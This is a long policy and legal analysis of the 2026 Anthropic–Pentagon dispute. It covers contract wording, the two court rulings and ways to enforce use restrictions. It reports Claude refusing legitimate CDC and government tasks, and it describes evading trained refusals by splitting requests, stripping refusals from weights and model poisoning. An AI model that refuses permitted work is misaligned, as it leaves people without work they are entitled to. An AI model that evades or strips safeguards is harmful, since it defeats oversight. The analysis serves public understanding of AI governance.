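
Within hours of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the Pentagon. The agreement rules out directing autonomous weapons, and OpenAI's July principles exclude mass domestic surveillance. As written, these limits are close to the two that Anthropic had refused to drop.

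Amodei did not think the limits were equivalent. In an internal memo that later leaked to The Information, he called the "safety layer" in the OpenAI agreement "safety theater" and accused both parties of lying about it. He was writing about a rival on the day Anthropic lost a major customer, so his opinion is weak evidence about the contract.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, left operational decisions to the government. "You don't get to weigh in on that," he told staff who might approve of one military action and oppose another, according to a partial transcript that Techdirt quotes from CNBC. This position is compatible with contractual limits, because a company can refuse a category of use without judging individual operations. Amodei had said much the same about Anthropic. The companies therefore differed less over who makes operational decisions than over which contract wording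 they would accept from the Pentagon.

Hegseth's instruction of 9 January covers every contract for AI services, so it applies to new agreements with Google and xAI too. Both companies had fewer restrictions to give up than Anthropic, because their public policies contain no specific ban on conventional weapons.

### Does a promise to follow the law add a limit?

A contract can mention autonomous weapons and surveillance without restricting either beyond existing law. A new Pentagon policy might let a drone choose its own targets where the old policy required a human decision, or an agency might lawfully buy location records and use a model to assemble them into profiles of millions of Americans. Whether the contract prohibits either use depends on the wording of the limit.

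| Wording of the limit | Drone under the new policy | Profiles from purchased records |
|---|---|---|
| "Any lawful use" | Allowed | Allowed |
| No use that current law or policy forbids | Allowed | Allowed |
| No use that a named, dated policy forbids | Forbidden if the old policy forbade it | Allowed unless that policy forbids it |
| A ban in the contract's own words | Forbidden if the ban covers it | Forbidden if the ban covers it |

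The wording in the second row can restrict the department less than it appears to, especially if it lists several statutes. A clause might forbid a model from directing autonomous weapons wherever law or policy requires human control. The department can then change what the clause forbids by changing its own policy, such as Directive 3000.09.

Such a clause does add a remedy, because if the department breaks the law with the model, it also breaks the contract, and the supplier may be able to end the agreement or sue. That could matter where no one else has standing to sue. But the supplier has to learn of the breach, which is unlikely if the work is secret, and the department's own lawyers are the first to decide what is lawful.

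Letting the law alone set the limits on AI use is defensible, because elected legislators made the law, it binds every supplier equally, and voters can change it, whereas nobody elected Amodei or Altman. But if Amodei is right that surveillance law has fallen behind what AI can do, "any lawful use" permits the new kinds of surveillance until Congress acts. Parnell's assurance that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal does not resolve the dispute, which is largely about mass collection that the law allows. An explicit ban in a contract would cover the gap for one supplier's models, and could expire once Congress had legislated.

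### The California judgment

Judge Lin suspended the government's measures on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. Her judgment covers the president's order, Hegseth's announcement and the designation under section 3252.

That section defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function or "otherwise subvert" it. Lin read this as a law about covert acts, which do not include a supplier openly insisting on a contract term or asking how a customer uses its product.

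The government's technical case had also narrowed. Michael first warned that Anthropic could shut Claude off or alter it during an operation. Anthropic gave evidence that it had no access to deployed models, and the government did not rebut it. The government then argued that the company might "poison" a future version before delivery. Lin answered that the Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model and that the Pentagon decides whether to install it. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, so its only remaining argument was that it did not trust Anthropic.

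Lin found serious faults in the procedure. The statute requires the Pentagon to tell Congress which milder measures it considered and why they would not work, but Hegseth discussed none in his letters. The department's rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. The assessment came instead from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

On free speech, Lin concluded that the government had punished Anthropic for criticising it in public. She relied on the timing, the language of the two announcements, and Michael's complaints about the press. Anthropic's restrictions had been in force for two years without anyone in the government calling them a security risk. She also noted that, according to a government filing, Anthropic might secretly alter its models whatever the contract allowed. If so, signing the Pentagon's clause would not have removed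 the supposed danger.

This part of the ruling is more open to doubt than the rest. The Pentagon had demanded "all lawful uses" months before the public quarrel, and Anthropic's final refusal was a public statement, so it is hard to separate the effect of refusing from the effect of refusing publicly. Lin put the burden on the government to show that it would have taken the same steps if Anthropic had refused in private, and the sweeping ban on other companies' dealings with Anthropic made that difficult.

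Anthropic lost its claim that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers. Lin also said the Pentagon may choose any AI supplier and may lawfully end its contracts with Anthropic.

### The D.C. Circuit's decision

In the Washington case, the court refused on 8 April to suspend the designation under section 4713. Clearinghouse's online case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, recounts that the judges weighed a limited financial harm to one company against judicial management of military AI procurement during a war. At the hearing in May, Judge Neomi Rao called the model "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

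On 25 September the D.C. Circuit upheld the designation by two votes to one in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, and Rao joined it. The definition in section 4713 covers the risk that "any person", not only an adversary, may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation so as to deny, disrupt or manipulate its function.

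Katsas reasoned that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude that had more than once stopped it from doing tasks for government users, and that the dispute over the overseas operation had left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. He accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but wrote, in a passage that Bot Mutiny quotes, that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

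Anthropic's lack of a remote off switch did not help its case. Katsas replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon can't use models "trapped in amber". His point about the technology is sound, because an armed force that wants current models has to keep accepting new ones, and testing cannot rule out a rare refusal.

But every AI developer trains its models to refuse some requests, and each new version may behave differently from the last. If deliberate training counts as manipulation whatever its motive, they could all meet that part of the definition. The statute still requires the agency head to find that exclusion is necessary and that milder measures are not reasonably available. Katsas was lenient on that requirement too, accepting Hegseth's preference for a "clean break" over the delay and cost of examining each contractor's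 use of Claude.

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that because "manipulate" comes at the end of a list that includes sabotage and malicious functions, it should have a similar meaning and cover only subversive and deceptive acts. In her view, Congress did not aim the law at a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions that the government dislikes. She also warned that whoever replaces Anthropic will have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same designation.

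Her reading fits the list better and gives the word "maliciously" some effect. The majority can answer that Congress wrote "any person" in the later law, although it could have reused "an adversary" from the earlier one. That change widens the set of people who can pose a risk, but it is weaker evidence that Congress also wanted to include open disagreement over contract terms.

### Why the two courts reached different results

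| Question | California | D.C. Circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
| Who can pose a risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| Broadest verb | "Otherwise subvert" | "Otherwise manipulate" |
| Source of the risk | None beyond that of other AI models | Restrictions that Anthropic trains into each version |
| Why the government acted | Public criticism | Refusal of an essential contract term |
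| Notice to Anthropic | Required beforehand | Sufficient afterwards |
| Milder measures | No sign that Hegseth considered any | A clean break was reasonable |
| Result | Designation set aside | Designation upheld |

The statutes' definitions explain part of the difference, because a supplier can meet one without meeting the other. According to Bot Mutiny, Katsas wrote that his court had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions about the narrower statute.

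The statutes do not explain why the courts disagreed about motive. Both courts accepted that Anthropic's statements on AI safety are protected speech, and they had much the same events before them, but they reviewed different government actions. Lin considered the designation together with the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings, which contained most of the angry language and went far beyond procurement. The D.C. Circuit reviewed only the exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain, which looks more like an ordinary response to a supplier that will not accept a contract term.

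The courts also disagreed about urgency. Lin saw none, because the Pentagon controls when it installs new models and kept negotiating after the designation. The D.C. Circuit accepted the need to act quickly. It added that any mistake over notice had done no harm, because the Pentagon sent its supporting documents on 19 March, Anthropic replied, and Hegseth declined to change his decision on 3 June. Lin's approach gives a supplier a chance to correct a technical misunderstanding before a designation harms it. Michael's early claim about switching Claude off suggests such a chance would have been useful.

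### The petition for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which the court may decline to do. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that the panel relied on a dictionary for key parts of its ruling, while Congress's words at the time point to different threats.

The case was still open in mid-November. On 20 November, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably rehear it, citing three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that sided with the executive. Three cases are a small sample, and because the court had chosen to rehear all of them, they are better evidence of how it rules after a rehearing than of how often it grants one.

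The California case may continue too. The government appealed against Lin's March order, and both sides agreed to put that appeal on hold until the D.C. Circuit had ruled.

### What a supplier may insist on, and what a customer may refuse

Both rulings leave the Pentagon free to refuse a supplier's limits and buy another model. No court has ordered it to sign a contract that forbids a lawful use, and neither court has ordered Anthropic to supply Claude without its limits. Hegseth threatened to force Anthropic to do so under the Defense Production Act but did not invoke it. Neither court decided whether the Act could force a developer to drop a usage restriction or retrain a model.

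The courts disagreed about how much a supplier can lose by insisting on a limit. Under the D.C. Circuit's decision, it can lose more than the contract in dispute, because Section 4713 lets an agency bar it from the agency's other contracts and from subcontracts on the agency's work. A small developer that sells mainly through defence contractors could lose most of its business this way, so it has a strong reason not to ask for limits. Lin's ruling protects a supplier from punishment for arguing its case in public and from a boycott of its private customers, but the supplier can still lose the sale.

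While defending the section 3252 designation, the Justice Department said that contractors could still use Claude for work unrelated to the Pentagon, and even as a general tool to write software for a Pentagon system, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. Those assurances concerned the designation that Lin set aside, so for now contractors cannot safely assume that they apply to the one that survives. CCIA, a trade association for technology companies, criticises the appeals decision in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) for widening what counts as a supply chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

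Neither court decided whether Claude is reliable enough for autonomous weapons, or whether surveillance law has kept up with AI. The judges were reviewing a procurement decision, so they did not need to answer either question, and they are poorly placed to test a model's reliability. The two banned uses also have no legal definition, so a supplier and a customer could agree on the same contract wording and still disagree about what it means.

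The rulings also leave open what happens if the Pentagon breaks a limit written into a supplier's contract, which Anthropic never accused it of doing. A court would have to decide whether the limit was binding, whether the supplier could stop work during an operation, and how it could prove a breach from secret records. Under Katsas's reasoning, a supplier that trains its model to refuse certain tasks could be a supply chain risk even if it has agreed to "any lawful use".

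## Enforcing use restrictions after a model is delivered

The model or the software around it has to block forbidden requests, or someone has to detect them afterwards and have the means to act, because a ban in a contract does not itself prevent them. How much of this a developer can do depends mainly on who runs the computers the model is on.

### The layers of enforcement

In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled in Anthropic's favour in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*. In the ruling, Judge Lin describes three protections on the commercial version of Claude: training, automated safeguards and the usage policy.

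A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, and the refusals are included in any copy of the model's weights (its learned parameters). Anthropic has trained Claude not to make biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapons, as the D.C. Circuit notes, and to follow a "constitution" of broader principles, such as respect for privacy.

Trained refusals work best when the request reveals its purpose, as a request for a nerve agent recipe does. The question "Is there a self-propelled gun in this picture?" reveals very little, because it is the same whether an analyst is sorting photographs or a drone will fire if the answer is yes. An agency could also split the surveillance of a million people into a million ordinary questions. Both uses that Anthropic refuses to allow the Pentagon are therefore hard to prevent through training alone.

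Automated detection uses a separate program that scores prompts or answers and can block those with high scores. It can compare many requests, so it has a better chance of catching the million questions. But like the runtime monitors that check operating conditions, it also rejects some legitimate work, and whoever runs the system can switch it off.

The remaining layers act after a suspected breach. Logs let investigators reconstruct what people asked and what the model answered. The developer can suspend a customer's access, and a contract can give it the right to audit the logs or end the agreement. All of these depend on someone being able to read the logs and willing to report what they contain.

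| Where the model runs | What the developer can see | What it can block | What it can change | What it can withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's own service | Usually prompts and answers | Requests, as they arrive | The model and the filters, at any time | Access, at once |
| Government cloud (Claude Gov) | Only what the customer reports | Only what the model's training leads it to refuse | Only the next version, if the customer installs it | Future versions |
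| Classified network, model handed over | The same, if secrecy rules allow the report | The same | The same | The same |
| Classified cloud, developer runs the safeguards | What the safeguards show to cleared staff | Possibly any request | The safeguards | Possibly access |
| Downloaded weights | Nothing | Only trained refusals, until a user removes them | Nothing | Nothing |

### The developer's own service

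A developer has the most control when customers reach the model through its own website or programming interface. The commercial version of Claude has real-time safeguards that detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene.

The same control can block legitimate work, as it did in 2025 when commercial Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). This was probably because a disease agency's ordinary questions about dangerous pathogens resemble those of someone who wants to make a weapon. Anthropic was still calling the problem "almost resolved" in emails to the Pentagon during the contract negotiations. Judge Lin found no sign that the CDC thought the restrictions were malicious or even negligent, or that it was unhappy with Anthropic's fix.

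When forbidden prompts are rare, a filter can block mostly legitimate ones, just as a detector raises mostly false alarms when targets are rare. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 is forbidden, and a filter catches 99% of those while wrongly blocking 0.1% of the rest. Out of a million prompts, it would block about 10 forbidden ones and 1,000 legitimate ones. At a disease agency, it would probably block a much larger share of legitimate prompts. The best remedy is to check who the customer is and loosen the filter for that customer alone, which requires a developer to know its customers well.

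### A government cloud

Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users, avoids most wrongful blocking because its automated safeguard cannot block anything. In June 2025 the government authorised Claude for unclassified cloud work at the highest security levels.

Anthropic's role on Pentagon systems ends when it provides the model to the department or a main contractor. Judge Lin's findings describe what control it has left:

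- A monitoring program gives each prompt a risk score, but Anthropic cannot read the scores.
- The program cannot intervene or affect the model's behaviour.
- Anthropic cannot see the Pentagon's prompts.
- It cannot "access, alter, or shut down" a model once the Pentagon has deployed it.

A deployed Claude model is also static. Anthropic can change it only by training a complete replacement, so new data cannot make the deployed model "drift", or get worse, as Emil Michael's memo for the Pentagon had warned. The cloud providers and the Pentagon test each replacement with prompts that imitate real tasks and compare the answers with baselines and human responses. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

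Judge Lin calls the military usage policy "a purely contractual limit". Trained refusals may still stop some forbidden requests, but they do not reliably enforce the two bans.

The customer's own concern is that it cannot see everything a supplier has trained into a model. At the appeal hearing in May, a government lawyer said there could be restrictions in Claude "that the government isn't aware of", according to Bloomberg Government. Tests can easily miss a rare restriction. By the 3/*n* rule, if a model refused one legitimate prompt in 10,000, testers would need about 30,000 prompts for a 95% chance of seeing at least one refusal.

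Using the unread risk scores would be an easy way to improve enforcement. A contract could require the Pentagon to report regularly to the supplier how many prompts scored high, without sharing their text, or it could let a government inspector review a sample. Under either arrangement, the supplier would learn more than it does now but gain no way to interfere with an operation.

### A classified network

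Secrecy makes a breach harder to discover, because the people who know about it may not be free to tell the supplier. A strike in Iran shows how little a developer may learn.

On 28 February 2026 a missile hit an elementary school in Minab and killed an estimated 120 children. Human rights groups and news organisations investigated and concluded that the missile was probably an American-made Tomahawk. The Next Web's *Anthropic’s CEO says he doesn’t know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that US Central Command was using the Maven Smart System, a Palantir targeting platform that uses Claude and other AI tools to propose targets, rank them and match them with weapons.

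In a June interview with Bloomberg, Dario Amodei said he did not know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike. "We don't know exactly how these models were used," he said. He also said that the use did not violate Anthropic's policies, because a human makes the final decision, and that he thought this principle "was obeyed here".

The Next Web is right that the two statements are difficult to reconcile. Amodei could know that the system was set up for human approval, but not whether an officer gave this target any real attention. American forces struck 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or one every 86 seconds on average. The reviews may still have been careful, since many officers work in parallel and may have prepared targets well in advance. The logs would settle the question, since they record when the software proposed a target, what the officer looked at, and when the officer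 approved it.

Anthropic has no access to such logs. Amnesty International USA complains that there has been no further information about the possible use of AI in the targeting decision. A supplier could ask for a contract under which cleared inspectors, independent of the commanders involved, audit a sample of approvals and report only whether the agreed limits were followed.

### OpenAI's conditions for classified work

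OpenAI tried to keep more technical control in the agreement it announced with the Pentagon in February. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists these conditions:

- The models run only in the cloud, not on "edge devices" such as a drone's own computer.
- OpenAI runs the safety software around the models, including classifiers that it can update.
- It does not supply models without safety training.
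- OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances stay involved.
- OpenAI can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks its terms.

OpenAI writes that this arrangement lets it "independently verify" that nobody crosses its red lines, which cover mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. If so, OpenAI has much of the ability to check use that Anthropic lacked with Claude Gov. It also appears to have more ways to interfere with its model than Anthropic had, which is odd because the Pentagon's case against Anthropic relied heavily on the fear that a supplier could do this during a war.

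The technical conditions matter because the contract wording is weaker than the red lines. The contract allows "all lawful purposes" and forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. On 2 March, the two sides strengthened the surveillance terms by adding a ban on deliberately tracking Americans, including with purchased data. OpenAI says the department's intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a new agreement to use its services.

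Anonymous critics who consulted an unnamed expert in national security law examined the conditions in Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*. Their objection about purchased data seems to predate the March wording, which largely resolves it, but their technical objections are harder to dismiss.

OpenAI's claim that fully autonomous weapons require edge deployment is too strong, because an AI model in the cloud can steer a weapon remotely, just as a human pilot can. The ban on edge devices rules out a drone that must keep choosing targets after jamming cuts its radio link, but not a weapon with a dependable link, such as a missile battery connected by cable.

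The critics also ask how OpenAI can keep full control of its safety software when the Pentagon insists that no company may dictate how it uses a model. If the software can block a lawful request, OpenAI has the veto that Defense Secretary Hegseth said no supplier would hold. Otherwise, the classifiers can only report what has happened. The critics think blocking some lawful uses is the only one of OpenAI's methods that might work, but none of the contract passages OpenAI has published gives it this power.

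Their expert also doubted that the Pentagon would let OpenAI's staff play a meaningful part in sensitive work. A security clearance makes a person eligible to see classified information but does not entitle them to see a particular operation.

If OpenAI's design works as the company describes, it is stronger than a usage policy alone. Publishing the clause on the safety software would answer the most important question without revealing anything about military operations.

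### Downloaded weights

Once a customer has downloaded a model's weights, the developer loses nearly every means of control. The customer can run the model without the developer's filters, and the developer cannot see the prompts or recall the copies. A customer with enough skill can also retrain the model to remove its refusals. The licence still applies, but the developer may have to rely on others to discover a breach, as when outside researchers reported Chinese defence work with Meta's Llama models.

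In daily use, an open-weight model is not very different from Claude Gov, since the developer cannot see or stop what the user does with either. The main difference is that a Claude Gov customer needs Anthropic for the next version. An armed force that downloads an open-weight model can use it indefinitely, which is a good reason to choose one if the force fears losing access during a war.

### Chips that verify where a model runs

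Hardware might let a developer keep some control over a model that runs on someone else's computers. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second processor that checks everything going in and out. If anyone tampers with the case, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the chip.

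The second processor could confirm the chip's approximate location by proving that it is near a trusted landmark. One way is to time its signed replies. A reply that arrives within a millisecond of the request cannot have come from more than 150 km away, because no signal travels faster than light.

The proposal's "controlled deployment" function is more helpful for enforcing use restrictions. The developer encrypts the weights so that only approved devices can run them, and only with agreed safeguards in place. The customer keeps its prompts private, and the developer knows that nobody has removed the safeguards. The customer's access could also be irrevocable, which would meet the Pentagon's objection to a supplier that might switch a model off.

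However, a chip's location is weak evidence of how it is used, because the same chip in an approved data centre could plan hospital deliveries and rank targets. A guaranteed filter would still make mistakes, and the customer could not override it in an emergency. Petrie and colleagues also suggest putting the devices in drones to verify the drones' programmed constraints, but they call this more speculative because it is very hard to stop an army from swapping out the chip when war begins.

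The full device was only a proposal in April 2025. The closest working technology was confidential computing, which encrypts data inside the hardware and can verify some facts about what is running. The versions for AI chips did not yet support work spread across several chips, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some form of their device is feasible, but they expect early versions to be less secure than the full design and to enforce simpler rules.

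### Systems that let a state replace the model

Wei and Shu (2026), in *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, start from the customer's fear of depending on a supplier. They describe five ways a supplier can influence military decisions. The supplier can build restrictions into the model, change the model in an update, threaten to withdraw it, or withhold information needed to explain a refusal. The fifth way is indirect, as staff may gradually adapt their practices to what the model will do.

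One proposed remedy is to treat the model as a replaceable part. State-owned software would send each task to a model, convert the answer into a standard format, check it against the state's rules and pass it to a person for approval. No model output could trigger an attack directly. The system would also run in a reduced mode when a model is unavailable, and would log the prompt, the model version and every human intervention.

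Investigators would need these logs after a strike like the one in Minab. The design would also make it easier for a state to accept a supplier's limits, since losing one model would not stop a mission. But it would do little to enforce those limits, because if one model refused to rank targets, the state's software could send the same request to another that accepted it. The decision, and the public's protection, would then depend on the state's rules.

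Replacing a model is also harder than a standard format makes it seem, because two models can use the same format and make quite different mistakes. The new model therefore needs its own tests before it takes over. A force that wants to switch quickly has to keep a second model tested and ready, and pay for both.

Wei and Shu describe their argument as conceptual rather than experimental, and they keep their design's internal methods secret, so nobody could build or test it from the paper alone. The Pentagon seems to have been some way from having such a system in March 2026, when it ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products and gave them up to 180 days to do so.

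## How AI limits compare with those on aircraft, components and exported arms

Armed forces bought products with restrictions on their use long before they bought AI. These restrictions appear in flight manuals, data sheets, software licences and export agreements, and buyers rarely argue about them. Comparing Anthropic's terms with these restrictions helps to show which terms followed ordinary practice and which were unusual for a supplier.

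### Speed and altitude limits in a flight manual

A Boeing 737-800 may fly no faster than 340 knots or Mach 0.82, whichever it reaches first, and no higher than 41,000 feet. American rules for large passenger aircraft require the maker to put such limits in the flight manual. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* also requires a statement that crews may not deliberately exceed the maximum speed in climb, cruise or descent, except with authorisation for a flight test or pilot training.

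An aircraft's maker works out its operating limits, and the FAA approves them. Test pilots fly the aircraft faster than any airline will. The maker then sets the speed limit far enough below the highest speed they reached that a crew is very unlikely to reach that speed by accident. Altitude and temperature limits depend on the airframe, engines and equipment, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2011).

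Crew size is also a limit. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Minimum flight crew* (2014) bases the minimum partly on each person's workload. A nearby rule limits engtine use in hot weather to the highest air temperature at which the maker has shown adequate cooling. Hotter air is excluded because the maker has not shown that cooling is adequate there, much as an unlisted condition falls outside a restrictive operational design domain.

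AI developers could copy two practices from these manuals. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Operating limitations* (2014) requires manufacturers to separate the approved parts of the manual clearly from the rest, so a pilot can tell a binding limit from advice. A system card has no such division, because no outside body approves any of it. Also, if the behaviour of air near the speed of sound determines the speed limit, the manual must describe the symptoms of going too fast, what the aircraft will probably do and how to recover. The equivalent for a vehicle classifier would describe for the crew what its mistakes look like in poor footage.

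A pilot's duty to obey the flight manual comes from the law, not from a contract with the manufacturer. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Civil aircraft flight manual, marking, and placard requirements* requires anyone operating a civil aircraft to comply with its limits. A pilot may depart from this rule only as far as an emergency requires. For other violations, the FAA can fine the pilot or suspend their certificate, and the flight recorder will usually show what happened.

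That rule covers only civil aircraft. An armed force is normally its own airworthiness authority, so it can permit flights outside the manual. In the US Navy, the Naval Air Systems Command can issue an interim flight clearance, which temporarily lets a crew exceed a published limit or fly in a configuration the manual does not cover. The manufacturer may supply data and advice, but the Navy decides whether to grant the clearance. The engineers who grant it are separate from the commander who wants the flight, which is a useful safeguard when a mission is urgent.

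### Ratings for chips and exclusions in software licences

An electronic component comes with a data sheet that lists its maximum ratings. Texas Instruments' data sheet for the LM741, a 1960s amplifier design, gives an operating range of −55 to 125 °C for the standard version and 0 to 70 °C for the cheaper LM741C. The company describes the two as identical except that it ensures the LM741C's performance only over the narrower range, so the chip may well work above 70 °C, but without a guarantee. By contrast, exceeding the maximum supply voltage, which is 22 volts either side of zero for the standard version, can destroy the chip.

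The manufacturer sets these figures from its own tests, and no regulator has to approve them for an ordinary part. An engineer can try running the chip at 90 °C, but doing so voids the guarantee and may destroy the chip.

Data sheets often exclude whole uses as well. In the mid-2010s, Texas Instruments printed a notice with its data sheets that withheld authorisation for life-critical medical equipment unless officers of Texas Instruments and the customer had signed a special agreement. Customers could use parts in military systems without the company having designated them for that purpose, but did so entirely at their own risk. They had to find out whether a part was good enough and bear the consequences if it wasn't.

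Companies write exclusions like these mostly because of the damages they might have to pay, and seldom because a test showed the chip failing in a ventilator. They also have almost no way to discover a breach. In 2022, researchers at the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, reported finding at least 450 foreign-made components in 27 Russian weapon systems, most of them from American companies. Those companies had about as much control over their chips as an AI developer has over model weights that others have downloaded.

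Older software licences contain similar clauses. Sun Microsystems' licence for Java, a widely used programming platform, required users to acknowledge that Sun had not designed the software for building or running a nuclear facility, and disclaimed any warranty for that purpose. A reactor's operator could accept that disclaimer and still use Java at its own risk. Apple's licence for iTunes, its music program, prohibited users from designing nuclear weapons or missiles with it, but this covered only purposes that American law already forbids.

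Amazon's 2016 terms for Lumberyard, a game engine, excluded use in live combat unless the US Centers for Disease Control certified a zombie outbreak. Amazon needed no evidence to write this clause and could not monitor its customers. The clause is one of the few software exclusions that specify who can override them.

### Conditions on exported arms and on Starlink

Governments that export weapons set conditions on what the buyer does with them. Under the US Arms Export Control Act, foreign governments may buy American arms for purposes such as legitimate self-defence and internal security, and need American consent to pass them on. Exporting governments base these conditions on a political judgement about the buyer. The selling government can relax a condition later, as the United States did in November 2024 when it let Ukraine fire long-range American missiles into Russia.

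A breach can stop further deliveries. After Israel used American cluster bombs in populated parts of Lebanon in 1982, the Reagan administration halted new exports of them to Israel for six years. But breaches are hard to establish. American inspectors visit foreign stores and count sensitive weapons by serial number, which lets them confirm who has the weapons but not which targets the owner has already fired at.

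Switzerland's rules had more immediate effects. In 2022 Switzerland refused, because of its neutrality, to let Germany send Ukraine about 12,000 rounds of Swiss-made ammunition for Gepard anti-aircraft tanks. Germany avoided the restriction by switching to the German company Rheinmetall, which set up a new production line in Germany. Ukraine had to wait more than a year for the first rounds, which Rheinmetall delivered in September 2023.

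Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, is a better precedent for AI because a private company applies the limits. SpaceX decides where its satellites provide service, subject to national licences and sanctions. Elon Musk said that in September 2022 Ukraine asked the company to activate coverage around Crimea for an attack on the Russian fleet, and that he refused. In February 2023, SpaceX's president said the company had taken steps to stop Ukrainian forces from using Starlink to control drones.

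SpaceX can detect and stop a forbidden connection because it runs the Starlink network. Musk refused to provide coverage over Crimea because of his view of the war and the law, although the satellites could have covered it. A government can reduce the risk of such a refusal by contract, and the Pentagon began paying for Ukraine's service in 2023. A government can also buy a military version of the network that gives it more control.

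### "Not certified above this altitude" and "you may not fly there"

Dean Ball worked on AI policy in the Trump White House, and EconTalk (2026) introduces him as the main staff author of the administration's AI Action Plan. In Hyperdimensional's *Clawed*, an essay he wrote days after the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, he distinguishes technical limits from policy limits by comparing two terms in a contract for a fighter jet. Under the technical limit, the maker has not certified the jet above a certain altitude, and an air force that flies higher loses its warranty. Under the policy limit, the air force may not fly the jet above that altitude.

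The first term is a technical limit. It sets out what the maker will vouch for and who pays if something breaks, but a commander with a good enough reason can still exceed the limit. The second is a policy limit, which takes that decision away from the commander. Ball thinks that armed forces should probably not accept policy limits and that companies should not try to impose them. Texas Instruments' notice on military use is a technical limit in this sense, and the Starlink decision on Crimea was a policy limit.

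Ball observes that no law allows technical limits in defence contracts while forbidding policy limits. He doubts anyone could write such a law, because the line between the two is "awfully hard to draw" in words that fit every case.

Flight manuals support his view. They include any limits that an aircraft needs to meet noise standards, which protect people on the ground. Under a fuel-efficiency rule in the Code of Federal Regulations, if a maker measures an aircraft's efficiency at a weight below its maximum safe take-off weight, the lower weight becomes an operating limitation. The aircraft would fly safely with the extra load, so this limit serves environmental policy, but the manual lists it alongside the maximum speed and presents both in the same way.

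OpenAI's condition that the Pentagon run its models only in the cloud is similar. It looks like an engineering requirement, but OpenAI presents it partly as a way to keep the models out of fully autonomous weapons. A supplier could also hide a policy limit by choosing what to test. A developer who disliked air strikes on cities could decline to test a target recogniser over streets, then truthfully tell the customer that it was not certified for urban use. A court applying a statute that banned policy limits would have to work out the developer's motive.

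Unlike legislators, the parties to a contract know which product and which use they are negotiating over, so they can write down the reason for each limit, the evidence that would justify removing it and the person who decides.

### The tank maker and the war

Critics of Anthropic's position often compare AI models to tanks. *Frontier AI, Anthropic, and the Limits of Vendor Power in War*, by Amuse on X, describes a manufacturer that sells tanks to the Pentagon and then objects to a lawful campaign. The tanks' software will not start without the company's approval. The essay argues that the manufacturer could have refused to bid, but that a company that sells weapons cannot then demand a share in command.

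The essay argues that the armed forces already test aircraft and missiles before using them, and that an "any lawful use" clause does not stop them from testing an AI model. It says the objection that AI makes mistakes and needs its maker's safeguards "confuses reliability with sovereignty." If the president stretches the law, the essay argues, the remedies are courts, Congress and elections, not a company's board.

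Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, adds a concern about dependence. His think tank, which is close to the Trump administration, filed the only outside brief on the government's side in the appeal. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but he objects to a company becoming embedded in military systems while keeping a "private veto over lawful operations". He thinks such a company creates operational risk even if it never intends sabotage.

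Palmer Luckey, the founder of the arms company Anduril, argues that the terms are too uncertain. Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment* quotes him asking what counts as "defensive" if a fleet parks off the coast of a country that regards the fleet's presence as an attack. Luckey wants such questions answered by someone voters can remove. He sells weapons with a good deal of autonomy, so he has a commercial interest in the answer.

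The case is most persuasive when there are many suppliers. A modern weapon contains software from dozens of companies, and Ball reports that the Pentagon worried about other contractors' products including Claude and carrying its restrictions. If each company may rule out some lawful uses, the armed force may use the weapon only in ways that all of them allow. Its planners might discover a conflict just before an operation, in a subcontract they have never read. Even a restriction that nobody ever invokes would burden planners, because careful ones would have to keep a substitute ready.

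The Pentagon had been trying to reduce such dependence before the dispute. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) describes an August 2025 guide on how contracting officers can obtain the intellectual property rights needed to modify military AI systems with or without the contractor's help. An armed force with those rights, the model's weights and enough skill could retrain a model that refused lawful work.

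Ben Thompson, who writes Stratechery, makes a harsher argument. Amodei has compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea. If AI is that powerful, Thompson writes, no government will let a private company keep the final say over it. The company must accept a subordinate position, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. Thompson may be right about how states behave, but his argument does little to show that the Pentagon was right, because it would justify seizing any leading AI company, including one that had agreed to every clause.

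### Ordinary contracts and other suppliers

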